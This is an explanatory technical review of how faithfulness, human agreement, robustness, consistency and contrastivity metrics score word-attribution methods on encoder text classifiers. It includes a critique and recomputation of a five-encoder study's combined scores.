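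On the short Yelp reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second. (These two models differ in training data as well as architecture, so the gap is not evidence about RoBERTa in general.)

Normalisation could separate models with equal raw scores. On AG-News, DecompX had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.58 on two encoders, but the normalised scores were 0.85 and 0.95. Normalisation could also reverse a ranking. With one method on short Yelp reviews, one encoder's score rose from 0.51 to 0.84, while another's rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

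To measure how much the rankings changed overall, Edin and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half. These are the correlations between raw and normalised rankings on the longer texts:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
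| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The paper concludes that normalisation substantially changes how models rank but mostly preserves how methods rank within a model. This holds for sufficiency on the sentiment datasets, but the effect on comprehensiveness there is small. A correlation of 0.87 among six models means that about one pair in fifteen swapped places. For sufficiency on SNLI, the ranking of models did not change at all. The low correlation for AG-News is based on only three models, so a single swap changes it a lot.

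Rankings of methods stay the same after normalisation because, for one model and one text, every method has the same two limits. Normalisation therefore only shifts and rescales the scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such a change cannot alter which explanation ranks higher.

Normalisation can still change which method has the better average over many texts. Suppose the possible scores run from 0 to 1 on one text and from 0 to 0.2 on another. Method A scores 0.60 and 0.05, and method B scores 0.50 and 0.10. A has the better raw average, 0.325 against 0.30. After normalisation, A's scores are 0.60 and 0.25 and B's are both 0.50, so B has the better average, 0.50 against 0.425. Such swaps were uncommon in the experiments, and Edin and colleagues consider raw scores good enough for ranking methods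 on a single model. Raw AOPC remains in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes it from log-probabilities, which have no lower bound and so could make the score ranges of different models differ even more.

Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on the IMDB-trained BERT and 0.44 on the IMDB-trained RoBERTa. The raw scores were 0.63 and 0.29, so normalisation narrowed the gap only from 0.34 to 0.31. The other methods also did worse on that RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suspect that it violates assumptions that most attribution methods share, such as the assumption that words contribute independently, but they did not test this. They also had only one copy of each model, so the cause could be a quirk of one training run.

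### The cost of finding the limits

Ordinary AOPC needs one pass through the model per word. Beam search needs roughly B × N² passes for a text of N words and a beam of size B, or 50,000 passes for 100 words and a beam of five. On an A100 GPU with BERT-base, a 100-word text took about a minute and a 512-token text took about ten minutes. The limits do not depend on the attribution method, so researchers can compute them once and reuse them for every method they test.

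A thousand 100-word reviews take about 17 hours on BERT-base, at a minute each, and about two and a half days on BERT-large, because each pass needs more computation.

A beam of five was enough for four of the five datasets, but AG-News needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues speculate that the AG-News classifiers respond only when several words are removed together, as in the OR model. Article length is not the reason, since the median AG-News article has only 37 words.

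If larger encoders combine words in more complex ways, they may need larger beams. A beam that is too small underestimates the upper limit, which makes normalised comprehensiveness too high. Using the same small beam for every encoder could therefore make the larger ones look more faithful than they are. Running the doubling procedure separately for each encoder avoids this problem.

### What this means for model size

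A larger encoder can get a higher raw score because it is more confident. Suppose a small encoder gives a review a probability of 0.80 and a large one gives it 0.99, while both give an empty text 0.50. If both respond to the same words in the same proportions, every fall in probability is 0.49/0.30 = 1.63 times as big on the large encoder. A comprehensiveness of 0.20 becomes 0.33 with the same ranking of words. Sufficiency rises by the same factor, which counts as worse. Normalisation removes this effect because both limits also grow by a factor of 1.63.

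The larger encoder may instead rely on fewer words, like f₂, which would improve both raw scores even if the attribution method were no better. The larger encoder could also pick up more redundant cues and behave more like the OR model, which would lower its raw comprehensiveness. It is hard to predict whether size will raise or lower the raw scores, so a trend in them across sizes has no clear interpretation.

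Carton and colleagues found that the two measures can even move in opposite directions as models improve. They tested the words that people had marked as reasons on RoBERTa and on simpler classifiers. Comprehensiveness was better on the stronger models. But on five of six datasets, keeping only the marked words preserved RoBERTa's predictions less well than it preserved those of logistic regression or a random forest, although RoBERTa was the most accurate. Both measures also kept fluctuating after RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off during training, so when training stops could affect a comparison of model sizes.

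Edin and colleagues recommend normalisation even when comparing two copies of one architecture trained from different random seeds. But their experiments cannot show how faithfulness changes with size, because the models range from 66 million parameters (DistilBERT) to 124 million (GPT-2) and don't include small, medium and large versions of one encoder.

### What normalisation does not fix

A normalised score of 0 means the worst possible order, not a random one, and the score of a random order still depends on the model. The average normalised score over all orders is 0.5 for the two linear models, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model. A normalised score of 0.6 is therefore better than chance on the OR model but worse than chance on the AND model.

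Trained models show the same problem. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) introduced the beam search that Edin and colleagues adapted, and applied it to a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. The best order it found had a comprehensiveness of 0.74, and the reverse of that order had 0.02. Random orders averaged 0.22 and LIME 0.68. If these scores are rescaled so that 0.02 becomes 0 and 0.74 becomes 1, random orders score about 0.28 and LIME about 0.92. For the GPT-2 model on SNLI, LIME's normalised scores were 0.62 for comprehensiveness and 0.61 for sufficiency. The comprehensiveness score seems decent, but removing the top-ranked words first had almost the same effect as removing them last, so the ranking carried little information.

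Edin and colleagues attribute the GPT-2 result to the replacement token. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they used its end-of-text token instead. Several of these in the middle of a sentence may disrupt the model, whichever words they replace. Normalisation cannot correct for this, because the limits it uses come from the same unnatural texts.

Normalising by the upper limit found through search might even make the problem worse, because the search looks for the masked texts that change the model's output most. If an encoder's output changes erratically on a few strange fragments, its upper limit rises and every method's normalised comprehensiveness falls. Zhou and Shah checked whether their search exploited such weaknesses and found no strong evidence that it did, but they tested only one RoBERTa model.

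Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) conclude in *Robust Infidelity* that faithfulness scores based on masking are useful for comparing explanations of one model but not for comparing models. They masked the highest-scored words one by one until the predicted class changed. On a dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments, a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier were about equally accurate, but BERT's prediction never changed on 9% of texts, compared with 86% for RoBERTa. As a result, RoBERTa's faithfulness score was much lower, at 11.8 against 30.4. But about 91% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's unchanged predictions were arguably correct.

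Normalised AOPC works poorly for texts where no order of masking changes the model's output much, because its lower and upper limits are then nearly equal. If the limits are 0.00 and 0.02, a negligible difference of 0.01 between two methods becomes a normalised difference of 0.5.

Comparing each explanation with random words gives every model the same reference point. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and count how often these preserve the prediction better than random sets of the same size. A win rate of 50% is therefore chance level for any model. On BERT-base with SST-2, LIME was significantly better than random on only 11.4% of texts, and attention, gradients and Integrated Gradients on none. The zeros are weaker evidence against these methods than they appear, because with 100 random sets per text, 500 texts and the paper's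 correction for multiple tests, the share of significant texts can only be zero or at least 10%.

Win rates also depend on how the test removes words. For one text generator with three billion parameters, attention scores had a win rate on sentence pairs of 86% when the test deleted the other words and 43% when it replaced them with words from other examples.

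## What do human agreement, robustness, consistency and contrastivity measure?

Mersha and colleagues compare five encoders and score attribution methods on agreement with human annotators, robustness to small edits, consistency between training runs, and contrastivity, which is how far the explanation for one class differs from the explanation for another. They do not test faithfulness. These properties are all worth knowing, but the formulas have faults, and some mostly measure how large a method's numbers are or how closely it resembles attention.

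### An earlier set of tests

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, had already scored attribution methods on five properties:

- **Human agreement:** whether the words that annotators marked rank near the top.
- **Confidence indication:** how well the scores predict the model's confidence.
- **Faithfulness:** how much performance falls as the top-scored words are masked.
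- **Rationale consistency:** whether two models that process a text similarly get similar explanations.
- **Dataset consistency:** whether two texts that one model processes similarly get similar explanations.

They tested BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets, with five trained copies of each model. Gradient methods that use the length of the gradient vector did best overall, although LIME came first for BERT on sentence pairs.

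They also scored random numbers as a control. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.52 over the five properties (each rescaled from 0 to 1), higher than sampled Shapley values at 0.48 and leave-one-out at 0.32. A method that contains no information about the model can therefore score higher on an average of several properties than one that does. Mersha and colleagues adapted two of the five properties, human agreement and rationale consistency, but reported no random control.

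### Human-reasoning agreement

Atanasova and colleagues measured human agreement with average precision, a standard measure from search. Annotators mark the important words without ranking them, and the score is

AP = Σ_k [P(k) × rel(k)] / n,

where rel(k) is 1 if the word at rank k in the method's list is a marked word and 0 if not, P(k) is the share of the top k words that are marked, and n is the number of marked words. If annotators marked three words and the method ranks them first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92.

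Mersha and colleagues keep the formula but change rel(k). Their annotators rank the important words, and a word counts only if the method gives it the same rank. In their example, "The movie was absolutely fantastic, fascinating, and delightful," the annotators' order is "fantastic", "fascinating", "absolutely", "delightful", "movie", and the method swaps the last two. The first three ranks match, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.6. Standard average precision would be 1, because the method's top five words are the five that the annotators chose.

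Other orders of the same five words give stranger results. The last column gives Kendall's correlation for comparison.

| Method's order | Human-reasoning agreement | Standard average precision | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the annotators' | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Last two words swapped | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| First two words swapped | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| "Movie" moved from last to first | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
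| Complete reversal | 0.07 | 1.00 | −1.0 |

Moving "movie" to the front pushes every other word down one place, so no rank matches and the score is 0. Reversing the whole list scores slightly higher because "absolutely" stays in the middle. The average over all 120 orders is 0.12, so a method that misplaces one word can score lower than a random order does on average.

Mersha and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that misreading a model can have severe consequences in fields such as medicine and law. However, the rule gives the lowest score in the table to a list that misplaces one word, so it does not single out dangerous errors.

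They also present ranking as a way to fix earlier work that compared the scores themselves, and cite Atanasova and colleagues as an example. But average precision already uses only the ranking.

DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching "likely too harsh" and proposed softer measures. One is token F1, which combines precision (the share of the method's chosen words that people marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the method chose):

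F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose people mark "fantastic", "fascinating" and "delightful", and a method's top three words are "fantastic", "fascinating" and "movie". Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. Another measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues vary the cut-off and calculate the area under the precision-recall curve.

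Measures of human agreement need careful annotation because people often mark only enough words to justify a label. A method then loses precision when it chooses a relevant word that nobody marked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive markings for parts of several datasets.

Even with ideal annotation, human agreement depends on the model as well as the explainability method. Atanasova and colleagues found higher agreement for BERT than for the two older architectures, and suggest that more accurate models tend to agree with people more.

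A model can also reach answers in ways that people would not. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base on a multiple-choice reading test. It got 65.7% of the answers right, and when they deleted the questions, it still gave the same answer 64% of the time. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would give the question little weight, and so would disagree with almost any human annotator.

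### Robustness

Mersha and colleagues measure robustness by editing a text, explaining it again and averaging the change in the words' scores. If s(k) is a word's score in the original text and s'(k) its score in the edited one, the result for one text is

AD = (1/K) × Σ_k |s(k) − s'(k) × rel(k)|,

where K is the number of words and rel(k) is 1 if the word appears in both texts. They then average over all texts, and lower is better.

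This formula depends on the size of a method's scores. If attention spreads evenly over 200 tokens, each token gets 0.005, and a 50% change in a token's score counts as 0.0025. If another method's score for "superb" falls by 5%, from 0.60 to 0.57, the change counts as 0.03, which is 12 times as much. Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the average change over 200 tokens cannot exceed 2/200 = 0.01, even if all the attention moves to different words.

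Rescaling every explanation to the same total size before comparing them would remove most of this problem, but the paper does not mention any rescaling. In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024), the problem affected a method called ABELE, which seemed stable when similar contexts surrounded the same adjective, partly because its scores were much smaller than those of the other methods.

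The formula's handling of missing words can also give a large penalty to an explanation that stayed essentially the same. Suppose an edit replaces "superb" with "excellent", and the method gives both words a score of 0.6. "Superb" is missing from the edited text, so rel(k) is 0 and the formula counts a change of 0.6. The sum leaves out the score for "excellent" because that word is not in the original.

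It is also unclear what a good result would be, because the paper lists masking, deletion, synonyms and "other modifications" as possible edits but doesn't specify which ones produced its numbers. Replacing a word with a synonym should leave the explanation nearly unchanged, but masking "superb" should change it, because masking removes the word the model relied on.

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, use a better-defined test:

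1. Replace at most a fixed number of words with synonyms.
2. Keep only edited texts for which the model's output changes by less than a small threshold.
3. Search these texts for the one whose word ranking differs most from the original ranking.
4. Report Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, where higher is better.

Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten has no effect on the result. On BERT, they got these results, averaged over three training runs (the last column, from removal tests on the same models, is for comparison):

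| Method | Stability, SST-2 | Stability, Yelp | Stability, AG-News | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.20 |
| Gradient length | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

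A random method scores below zero because the search keeps the worst match it finds, and a method whose scores change on every run is likely to produce a bad one. This probably lowers LIME's result too, since its scores also vary between runs. But LIME is among the most robust methods by Mersha and colleagues' formula, so whether a method counts as robust can depend on the test.

LIME also has the best comprehensiveness in the table and nearly the worst stability. A stable method can be inaccurate. For example, a method that always ranked the words from left to right would score a perfect 1 under synonym replacement without using the model.

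There are many ways to compare two rankings, and the choice can change how similar they appear. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, explained a DistilBERT classifier with LIME. In one patient's description of heartburn, they changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" remained the top-ranked word in the explanation, while "choking" rose from fourth to second. The similarity of the two explanations was 0.10, 0.50 or 0.90, depending on the measure.

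The measure that gave 0.10 is called Kendall's tau in the paper, but the printed formula counts the positions where the lists have different words. Human-reasoning agreement uses nearly the same rule. Burger and colleagues found the first measure much too sensitive. On short tweets, they could push similarity below 50% for every text under that measure, but for none under an overlap measure weighted by score size. They attribute the high success rate to LIME's own instability rather than to the edits.

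They recommend rank-biased overlap for most purposes. It averages the share of words that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, giving more weight to the shares near the top. They also propose partial credit for synonyms, so that "vomit" and "puked" do not count as unrelated.

In any such test, a change in the explanation may be correct, as Ju and colleagues point out, because the model may process the edited text differently even if it gives the same label. With two classes, a model that guessed at random would repeat its label half the time. Yin and colleagues limit how much the output can change, which is stricter than requiring the same label, but they accept that low stability could still come from either the model or the explanation method. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, instead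 make small edits that change the model's behaviour and check whether the explanation changes too.

If a larger encoder handles synonyms more uniformly than a smaller one, its explanations will look more robust with any reasonable explanation method. The higher robustness score would then reflect a real improvement in the model rather than in the method.

### Consistency

For consistency, Mersha and colleagues take two models with the same architecture but different random seeds. For each text, they average the attention weights over all layers of each model and calculate D_A, the distance between the two averages. They also calculate D_E, the distance between the two models' explanations. The score is

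ρ = Spearman's correlation between D_A and D_E over all texts.

A high consistency score means that the two models' explanations differ most on the texts where their attention differs most, not that the explanations are similar. Suppose the attention distances for three texts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Explanation distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 give a perfect score of 1, but so do distances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, even though the explanations then differ greatly on every text.

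If the explanation consists of attention weights, D_A and D_E come from the same numbers, so the score will be close to 1 whatever the models do. Attention scored 0.9999 for every encoder in the study. Such a score doesn't show that different models' attention ranks tokens similarly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked the tokens of ten sentences by attention in ten variants of a language model, and the rankings from different variants had an average correlation of only 0.64. Consistency as defined here would be near 1 for those variants too, though the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

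(The sign of ρ needs care as well. Mersha and colleagues allow either Euclidean distance, which falls as two vectors become more alike, or cosine similarity, which rises. Using one for attention and the other for explanations would turn a positive result into a negative one.)

A companion paper, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025), calls the metric "Attention Reasoning" and describes it as alignment with the model's internal attention patterns. This name is fairer, but researchers dispute whether attention weights show what a transformer relies on, so alignment with them is weak evidence for a method.

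Atanasova and colleagues' original version compares the models' activations, the numbers each layer passes on, instead of their attention weights. It also includes untrained models, so some pairs differ greatly in their activations. This version avoids the circularity because no attribution method in their study used activations directly as scores. Averaging activations over layers is still a crude summary of how a model processes a text.

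A simpler approach is to measure how well explanations agree across seeds. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned two copies of each encoder that differed only in the starting weights of the layers above it. For texts that both copies gave the same label, they took the top 25% of tokens from each explanation and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random selections would score about 14%.

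They compared BERT and RoBERTa with DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, smaller versions with half as many layers. Averaging their results over the four datasets gives:

| Method | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 69% | 77% | 56% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 63% | 74% | 61% | 70% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53% | 74% | 40% | 59% |
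| KernelSHAP | 65% | 70% | 60% | 63% |

With every method, the smaller encoder in each family had higher average agreement. This is some of the more direct evidence on size, but it is limited because each comparison uses a single pair of training runs per dataset. The small models also learned partly by imitating larger ones, so they differ in more than size. The gap is much smaller for KernelSHAP than for Integrated Gradients.

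As a control, Zafar and colleagues compared a trained model with one whose top layers had random weights. If explanations reflect what a classifier has learned, they should overlap much less between these two models than between two trained copies. This was true for KernelSHAP, where the average overlap was 29% for the trained and untrained models and 65% for two trained copies. For gradient length, the overlaps were 69% and 68%, so training the classifier made almost no difference. The control is limited because the "untrained" model kept its encoder weights, and words that strongly affect the encoder might rank highly with any classifier on top.

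Later work found similar problems. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used four seeds and a training method designed to make explanations more faithful, but the overlaps between seeds were still only 0.41 to 0.56. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens, which improved agreement between seeds in 8 of 12 cases.

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. They explained two short texts with LRP, which always gives the same scores for the same model and text, so all the variation came from retraining. Explanations from different seeds had a correlation of only 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Restricting the comparison to the 50 models with the closest accuracies,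 between 95.3% and 95.6%, did not make the explanations more consistent. For one article, the explanations from two seeds emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while those from a third emphasised nouns such as the French words for "parties" and "government".

The task strongly affects how consistent explanations are across training runs. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models per task and measured how well each explanation correlated with the average of the others. When the label depended only on whether a sentence contained "John" or "James", the correlation was nearly perfect. When one class always contained "John" and the other had a random word in its place, the correlation for texts without "John" fell to about 0.7, because no word in those texts marked their class.

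These figures look better than the earlier 0.15 and 0.39 partly because an average is less noisy than a single explanation. If explanations from any two seeds have a correlation of r, each has a correlation of roughly √r with the average over many models, so 0.7 with the average corresponds to about 0.5 between two seeds.

An accurate method can still produce low agreement between copies of a model trained from different seeds. Zafar and colleagues suggest that text often contains several words pointing to the same class. If one copy relies on "superb" and another on "excellent", faithful explanations should differ. Agreement across seeds is therefore easiest to interpret alongside a faithfulness test on each copy. Without one, lower agreement for larger encoders could mean that the method is less accurate on them or that they have more ways to reach the same label.

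### Contrastivity

An explanation for "positive" should normally differ from an explanation for "negative". Mersha and colleagues measure the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)).

P(i) is the importance of word i for one class, and Q(i) is its importance for another. A higher score is better. The formula requires each set of importance values to be non-negative and add up to 1, but many attribution methods produce negative values.

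Take the earlier film review, where "superb" scored +0.6, "acting" +0.1 and "thin" −0.3 for "positive". Suppose the scores for "negative" are the same with the signs reversed. The formula then asks for the logarithm of 0.6/(−0.6), which does not exist as a real number. The scores need some conversion first, and the paper does not specify one. Common choices give completely different answers:

| Conversion | "Superb", "acting", "thin" for positive | Same words for negative | KL divergence |
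|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.32, 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Softmax after doubling every score | 0.65, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.28, 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 0.86, 0.14, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | infinite |

Taking absolute values makes two exactly opposite explanations look identical. If the softmax is used instead, the result depends on the size of the scores, as it does for robustness. An encoder with more confident output could then get larger scores and look more contrastive, even if the same words matter.

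Attention weights already meet the formula's requirements, but they are the same for every class, so P and Q are equal and the divergence for any single text should be exactly 0. Mersha and colleagues report values for attention that are low but above 0. They may have compared explanations of texts with different predicted labels, which would measure differences between the texts as well as between the explanations.

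A high value is not necessarily good either. If a method gives each word a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each class, and rescales each class's numbers to add up to 1, the KL divergence between two classes' explanations is about 0.5 on a long text. The differences between these explanations are unrelated to the model.

In a two-class task, there may be no contrastivity to measure. The two probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients therefore give the two classes exactly opposite scores when they explain probabilities. The explanation for the second class adds no information, and the contrastivity score depends only on the conversion and the size of the attribution scores.

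With three or more classes, it makes more sense to explain a specific contrast. A researcher can apply the attribution method to the difference between two raw class scores, z_A − z_B, and keep the signs. A positive attribution score then means that the word favours class A over class B. The researcher can test the explanation's faithfulness for that contrast by masking the highest-scored words and checking whether the difference shrinks.

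Atanasova and colleagues' confidence indication also links differences between classes to the model's behaviour. They subtract each word's score for the other class from its score for the predicted class, add up the differences, and fit a simple regression to predict the model's confidence from the total. With more than two classes, they use the largest, smallest and average differences. The measure is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. Random scores would predict confidence poorly, however much they differed between classes. LIME, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values did best, which is unsurprising because all three calculate their scores from changes in the model's output.

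## What did the study of five encoders find?

The study that Mersha and colleagues published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025 tested six attribution methods on five encoders of different sizes and scored every combination on the four metrics just described. LIME did best overall, and it agreed with human annotators more on the largest encoder than on the smallest. However, most of the paper's combined scores don't match what its own formula gives. With the formula applied correctly, LIME still leads, but its combined score hardly changes with encoder size. Gradient times input, which seemed to improve on larger encoders, gets worse on them.

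### The experiment

Mersha and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on two sentiment datasets. One has 50,000 IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the other has 31,016 tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. They used 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing.

The researchers then applied LIME, SHAP, gradient times input, Grad-CAM, LRP with the epsilon rule, and attention weights. To measure human-reasoning agreement, they drew 100 random texts from each dataset, and three machine-learning experts ranked the most important words in each.

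| Encoder | Parameters | Layers | Width | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 14.5 million | 4 | 312 | 30,000 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 12 | 768 | 30,000 |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 24 | 1024 | 30,000 |
| XLM-R large | 550 million | 24 | 1024 | 250,000 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 750 million | 48 | 1024 | 50,000 |

The last row is uncertain. Mersha and colleagues call their largest model DeBERTa-xlarge in the results tables but DeBERTa-large in the text, where they give it 1.5 billion parameters. Microsoft's model card lists 750 million for the xlarge version. That fits the size formula given earlier, which gives about 600 million parameters for 48 layers of width 1024, not counting the embedding table. The version with 1.5 billion is DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge, which according to Microsoft uses vectors of 1536 numbers and was trained on 160 gigabytes of text, twice as much as the xlarge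 version.

Either model would be the largest of the five, so the order of sizes doesn't change. But one is 1.4 times the size of XLM-R large and the other is 2.7 times, which would affect any plot of explanation quality against parameter count.

### From the smallest encoder to the largest

Each cell shows the IMDB results for TinyBERT, then DeBERTa. Lower is better for robustness, and higher is better for the other three metrics.

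| Method | Human-reasoning agreement | Robustness | Consistency | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.8774 → 0.9685 | 0.0056 → 0.0092 | 0.9665 → 0.9895 | 0.7065 → 0.5766 |
| SHAP | 0.4135 → 0.6625 | 0.0356 → 0.2139 | 0.9002 → 0.9775 | 0.6449 → 0.5448 |
| LRP | 0.6427 → 0.1984 | 0.3214 → 0.9124 | 0.9417 → 0.9887 | 0.7723 → 0.9371 |
| Gradient times input | 0.0782 → 0.3133 | 0.1108 → 0.3012 | 0.9341 → 0.9799 | 0.7488 → 0.3942 |
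| Grad-CAM | 0.1437 → 0.6497 | 0.0237 → 0.0367 | −0.9593 → −0.9749 | 0.5689 → 0.3641 |
| Attention | 0.1658 → 0.0653 | 0.0020 → 0.0073 | 0.9999 → 0.9999 | 0.1546 → 0.0384 |

The effect of size depended on the method and the measure. Agreement with people was higher on the largest encoder for four methods and lower for LRP and attention. Robustness got worse for every method, and SHAP's explanations changed six times as much on DeBERTa as on TinyBERT. Contrastivity fell for every method except LRP. All of these changes went in the same direction on the tweets. LRP is the most striking case because, on DeBERTa, it had the best contrastivity of any method but the worst robustness, and its agreement with people had dropped by more than two thirds.

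Some of these scores can be misleading. Attention has the best robustness, but its worst possible score on a 200-token review is 0.01, so DeBERTa's 0.0073 would be closer to the worst score than to the best.

LIME's agreement of 0.9685 is also surprisingly high for a metric that requires exact ranks. If the annotators ranked five words per text, the best score short of perfect would be 0.8, for a list with the first four words right and the last one wrong. To average 0.9685, LIME would have to match the annotators' exact order on at least 85 of the 100 reviews. But LIME's order can change between runs on the same text, and three people would probably not rank five words identically that often. Perhaps the lists were very short, or the scoring was looser than the published description.

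### The models in between

Several scores dip between TinyBERT, the smallest encoder, and BERT-base. LIME's agreement on IMDB drops from 0.8774 on TinyBERT to 0.6981 on BERT-base, then recovers to 0.8903 on BERT-large. On tweets it drops further, from 0.7566 to 0.4689, then rises to 0.8023. LRP's contrastivity and the agreement of gradient times input also dip at BERT-base on both datasets, but SHAP's agreement does not. Mersha and colleagues describe LIME's agreement as improving with model complexity and don't discuss its dip, although on IMDB the dip is twice as large as the whole gain from TinyBERT to DeBERTa.

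The dip could come from one poor training run of BERT-base. It could also be related to TinyBERT, whose developers trained it to imitate a larger BERT rather than only on text.

Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large gives the study's best evidence on size, because the two models share a design, a vocabulary and a training recipe. The comparison supports the main trends. On both datasets, every method's score on every metric changed in the same direction as it did between TinyBERT and DeBERTa (attention's consistency stayed at 0.9999). But the amount of change is hard to trust when one of the two models has an unusual score. LIME's agreement on IMDB is 0.19 higher on BERT-large than on BERT-base, but only 0.01 higher than on TinyBERT.

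LIME's agreement rose by 0.054 from BERT-large to the next larger model, XLM-R large. Both have the same number of layers, of the same width, so something other than depth or width contributed to the increase. XLM-R large also has a much bigger vocabulary. From XLM-R large to DeBERTa, which has twice as many layers, agreement rose by only 0.024.

From BERT-base upwards, 46 of the 48 series of scores (six methods, four metrics and two datasets) either rise at every step or fall at every step. The other two, attention's consistency scores on each dataset, stay constant. This pattern is stronger than one would expect from four models of three different designs, 100 annotated texts per dataset and methods as noisy as LIME. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the pattern would recur.

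### The explanation for LIME's lead

Mersha and colleagues think LIME matches human reasoning best because it builds a simple approximation for each prediction and focuses on the most relevant words. They think gradient methods depend on the behaviour of the entire model, which adds noise when the model has many parameters.

Locality doesn't separate the methods very well, because all six explain one prediction at a time. A gradient is the most local, since it describes the model at exactly one input, while LIME fits its surrogate to copies of the input that have lost half their words on average. KernelSHAP trails LIME by 0.31 on DeBERTa even though it also fits a local surrogate, so using one doesn't seem to explain LIME's success.

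The argument also doesn't explain why LIME should do *better* on larger encoders, whose predictions may be harder to capture with one score per word. Larger encoders may rely more on words that people would also choose, and the study has no test to distinguish this from an improvement in LIME's accuracy.

### Recomputing the combined score

The combined score is a weighted average of the four metrics:

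combined score = w₁ × agreement + w₂ × (1 − robustness) + w₃ × consistency + w₄ × contrastivity.

The weights add up to 1, and Mersha and colleagues set each to 0.25. They subtract robustness from 1 because it is the only metric on which lower is better. For LIME on TinyBERT with IMDB, the result is

(0.8774 + 0.9944 + 0.9665 + 0.7065) / 4 = 0.8862,

which matches the published figure. Most of the others don't match. This table applies the formula to the study's own IMDB results and gives the published score in brackets wherever it differs.

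| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.8862 | 0.8473 (0.8755) | 0.8797 | 0.8873 | 0.8814 (0.8611) |
| SHAP | 0.7308 | 0.7507 | 0.7362 (0.7427) | 0.7305 (0.7504) | 0.7427 |
| LRP | 0.7588 | 0.5686 | 0.5542 (0.7329) | 0.5430 (0.6741) | 0.5530 (0.6809) |
| Gradient times input | 0.6626 | 0.6120 (0.6569) | 0.5858 (0.6741) | 0.5869 (0.6865) | 0.5966 (0.7062) |
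| Grad-CAM | 0.1824 (0.6621) | 0.1698 (0.2355) | 0.2355 (0.6906) | 0.2505 (0.6934) | 0.2506 (0.6965) |
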